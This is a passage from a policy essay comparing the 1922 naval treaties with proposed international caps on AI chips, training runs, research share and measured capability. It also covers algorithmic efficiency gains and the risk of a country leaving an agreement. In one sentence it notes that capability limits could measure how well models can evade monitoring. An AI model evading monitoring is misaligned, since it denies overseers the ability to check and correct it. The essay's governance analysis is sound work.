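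A government afraid of losing to a rival might choose differently from a company that has customers to keep. If the government diverted 90% of the 100,000 chips to a single project, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in just over four months. The second step of the argument is therefore more useful as a warning about what a determined government could do than as a prediction of what most developers would do. Similarly, Hughes wanted a rule that excluded Britain's two giant battleships even though Britain might never have built them.

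### Reuse, copying and users

A battleship took up part of its country's tonnage limit for twenty years, but a chip can be used for another training run as soon as one ends. If the example country replaced its chips as they wore out, it could complete about 600 runs of 10^26 FLOP in twenty years.

The example country could complete ten successive runs of 10^26 FLOP on the same model in less than four months. Those runs would add up to 10^27 FLOP, so a per-run cap would have to count a model's earlier training. The limit on single ships did not have this problem, because no navy could join two old cruisers to make a battleship. An agreement could also limit how many large runs a country began each year, as the 1922 timetable limited how many battleships each of the three largest navies could begin. That would be a third cap, though, and it was unnecessary for ships once the limits on total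 tonnage applied.

Because a trained model can be copied, the chip-stock cap limits how many copies a country can run at once, which is the nearest equivalent to a navy's number of ships. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces. If the 100,000 chips managed only a tenth of their useful speed when running it, they would produce, in round numbers, 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies writing 50 tokens a second each.

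This would also change what the countries bargained over. A rival with 60,000 chips, the same proportion Japan accepted in 1922, could train just as large a model under a 10^26 cap, but it would complete about nineteen such runs a year instead of thirty and could run 600,000 copies instead of a million. Japan's admirals feared that a smaller fleet would lose one decisive battle, whereas a country with fewer chips would have an equally good model and get less work out of it.

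A breach of the per-run cap would matter more than a breach of the limit on single ships, because models can be copied. When *Nachi* came out 1,250 tons too heavy, Japan had one overweight cruiser. A developer that secretly trained one oversized model could install it on every chip it owned within days. If the developer published the model or someone stole it, people anywhere could run it. The 1922 treaty banned the sale of warships to other navies, but people could copy and run a stolen model without a shipyard or harbour.

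AI also differs from warships in having civilian uses. NIPP (2026), an American nuclear and defence policy think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing both make a "category error" when they treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. Inspectors can count the first two, which are physical, and a chip-stock cap would directly limit computing power. NIPP's objection therefore does little to weaken the case that counting and capping physical inputs to AI is feasible.

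Limits on battleships saved taxpayers money, and nobody outside the navies and shipyards lost much by them. Limits on chips would leave less AI for every business and household that uses it. Governments would probably set the chip-stock cap high for that reason, which would leave plenty of room for training. A per-run cap burdens users much less, since it does not affect them until they want a better model. But it doesn't restrict what a developer can do with a finished model, including giving it longer to work on each problem or running a hundred thousand copies to do AI research.

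### Gains in efficiency

Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation every year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so they could compare models from different years that had never taken the same test. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Earlier estimates were lower, including the threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rate of 3.22, with a range from 1.54 to 6.75. This estimate is only indirect evidence about training, because it comes from the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on difficult science questions, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

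| Estimate | Gain per year | Time until a tenth of the computation is enough | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1.3 years | 7,800 times |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 2.1 years | 240 times |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, low end | 1.54 times | 5.3 years | 9 times |
| The same, high end | 6.75 times | 1.2 years | 14,000 times |

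At the sixfold rate, a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP per run could match today's 10^26 models in 1.3 years. A fixed per-run cap would therefore lose its effect faster than any naval limit did. American designers, for example, took four years to double the side armour of their treaty cruisers.

A per-run cap might slow these gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. When they retrained small models without individual improvements, they found that those improvements together explained less than a tenfold gain. They thought that untested improvements would add less than another tenfold. Most of the rest seemed to come from methods that help more as runs get larger. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times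 less computation than an older design to reach modest accuracy, and 29 times less to reach higher accuracy.

A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5 times a year, while a hundredfold gain is only about 1.5 times. If a cap stopped runs from growing, developers might get closer to the lower rate. But the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, developers would still be working at a scale where the transformer and similar methods give large gains. They could also keep inventing new methods, and Anthropic has recently advanced the frontier with models below the cap.

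backslashN draws a gloomy conclusion from Anthropic's figures. *Plan A*, the scenario of an American-Chinese deal, makes research public on the assumption that inspectors will be watching every group of chips large enough to use it. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, backslashN writes, hidden chips might become dangerous much sooner, or might be already. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, a stronger model than most of those Anthropic was describing, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since then would cut this to 10^26.

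If that guess is right, small hidden groups of chips are not yet a threat. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside inspected sites, would need almost 200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. But if efficiency improved sixfold a year for three more years, training the same model would take less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the sixteen chips could finish in eleven months.

Scher and colleagues accept this reasoning and would therefore restrict research as well as runs. Without such a restriction, they write, the chip clusters that inspectors must monitor would shrink to a third of their size each year. Their limit would fall from sixteen chips to one in about two and a half years, and ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, and cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer alone cut the computation needed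 by a factor of 7.2. Under their proposal, inspectors would allow only approved training methods in medium-sized runs, and governments would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers able to find new ones. The naval treaties, by contrast, limited a ship's weight and left designers free to improve its engines.

### Whether the two caps are the right pair

Even if neither cap works alone, the two together might not be enough, or another measure might replace one of them. Scher and colleagues don't cap each country's total chip stock, which makes sense because they want to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Such a cap matters more to a government that wants to keep a balance between countries, like the one set by the treaty's 5:5:3 ratio.

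Some dangerous systems would escape both caps. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computation used to build it. It reports that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, on chips about fourteen times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. It also describes a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Neither project would come near a limit of 10^25 FLOP. The 1922 treaty had a similar gap, since it put no limit on aircraft. The two caps are a reasonable answer to the risk from very capable general models, but governments would need other rules for specialised weapons.

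Harmless projects can have the opposite problem of exceeding the run cap. *Article IV*, a draft treaty article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let the treaty's council exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology from its limit of 10^24 FLOP by a two-thirds vote. Japan's use of exempt support ships suggests that the council should consider how easily a developer could convert an exempt model to another purpose.

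### Alternatives to the pair

Three other kinds of limit would avoid some of these problems. The table shows whether each of them, and the pair of caps, would prevent the main failures of the naval treaties.

| Naval failure | Chip-stock cap and per-run cap | Cap on research share | Limit on measured capability | Per-run cap that tightens each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many cruisers built to the maximum size | Partly, by limiting runs per year | Partly, by limiting research of every size | No | No |
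| One ship that outclasses all others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| More fighting power from the same weight | No | Slows it | Yes | Yes, if the schedule keeps pace |
| False weights and convertible ships | No | No, and classification adds a new risk | Partly | No |
| A member leaves and builds freely | Partly, by limiting what it starts with | No | No | No |

Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it as capability work or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think a year is too short to make AI safe and would use it to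 set up a more lasting agreement.

A company gains nothing under this rule by dividing one big run into thirty small ones, because all thirty count towards the same share. Unlike either cap in the pair, the rule also restricts the experiments that produce efficiency gains. But it would not cap the size of a run. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could put its 15 percent into a single run of almost 5 × 10^26 FLOP each year.

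Distinguishing capability work from other work would cause the most trouble. Japan's submarine tenders were support ships until Japan put flight decks on them. Similarly, a project to make models safer can also make them more capable. Larsen and Dean would count anything with a capability benefit as capability work, but they admit that this is hard to define crisply. The longer web version of their proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), estimates that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of a company's total, a company that reports using 15 percent for capability work could be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. That error would still be smaller than outsiders' errors about the size of single runs.

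Governments or companies could instead limit a model's measured capability, however its developer trained it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) would base common limits partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computation alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

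Perplexity is also disputed as a measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so its models get lower perplexity per token and would appear closer to any shared limit. Kaplan's objection that such measures miss reinforcement learning applies to OpenAI's own models. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capability tests against o3's 149. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well the models can evade monitoring and how much AI development work they do themselves.

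The scale built by Ho and colleagues is another candidate. It rates each model's ability and each test's difficulty on the same scale, so that a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But a single number doesn't show specialisation. Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a test involving images. A model could stay below an overall limit and still be exceptionally good at breaking into computers, much as Germany's *Deutschland* stayed near a cruiser's weight but carried 11-inch guns.

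Naval negotiators never agreed on a measure of fighting value, and they could not test one without a war. AI evaluators can test a model whenever they have access to it. That makes a capability limit the best answer to efficiency gains, because a model gets the same score even if better methods let a developer train it with a tenth of the computation. But a developer could hold back some training until the tests were over, as Japan fitted *Mogami* with larger guns after the treaty expired. A capability limit also would not restrict how many copies of a model anyone ran.

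Lifland and colleagues would apply a capability limit to the use of models in AI research. For example, a company might be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, so its newest model could not help build the next one. Once outside assessors were ready, they would prefer to cap the level of risk, for example at less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. They admit that such judgments are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

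The simplest fix is to lower the per-run cap each year as methods improve. If the cap started at 10^26 FLOP and efficiency rose sixfold a year, governments would have to lower it to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 5 × 10^23 after three. If they had planned for only threefold gains, the cap after three years would be 3.7 × 10^24, enough to train models as capable as ones that would have needed 8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

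A fixed schedule depends on a forecast, and the trend can change quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. Radar Digital reports that capability tests did not show a matching acceleration, so negotiators would also have had to decide which trend to follow.

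Regulators would instead face pressure to raise a fixed threshold, because they would have more models to supervise as more passed it. The naval powers made only one major change to the battleship limit, raising it in 1938. A schedule of reductions written into the agreement would at least make each lower figure automatic, so a government that wanted a looser cap would have to persuade the others.

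None of the three alternatives would do much about a country that left the agreement, which is the danger R Street sees in the naval treaty. Japan's rivals had two years' warning, and *Yamato* then took Japan four years to build. A country that had 100,000 H100-equivalents when it left an AI agreement could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. With a million chips, which a per-run cap or a capability limit would let it keep, it would need 12 days.
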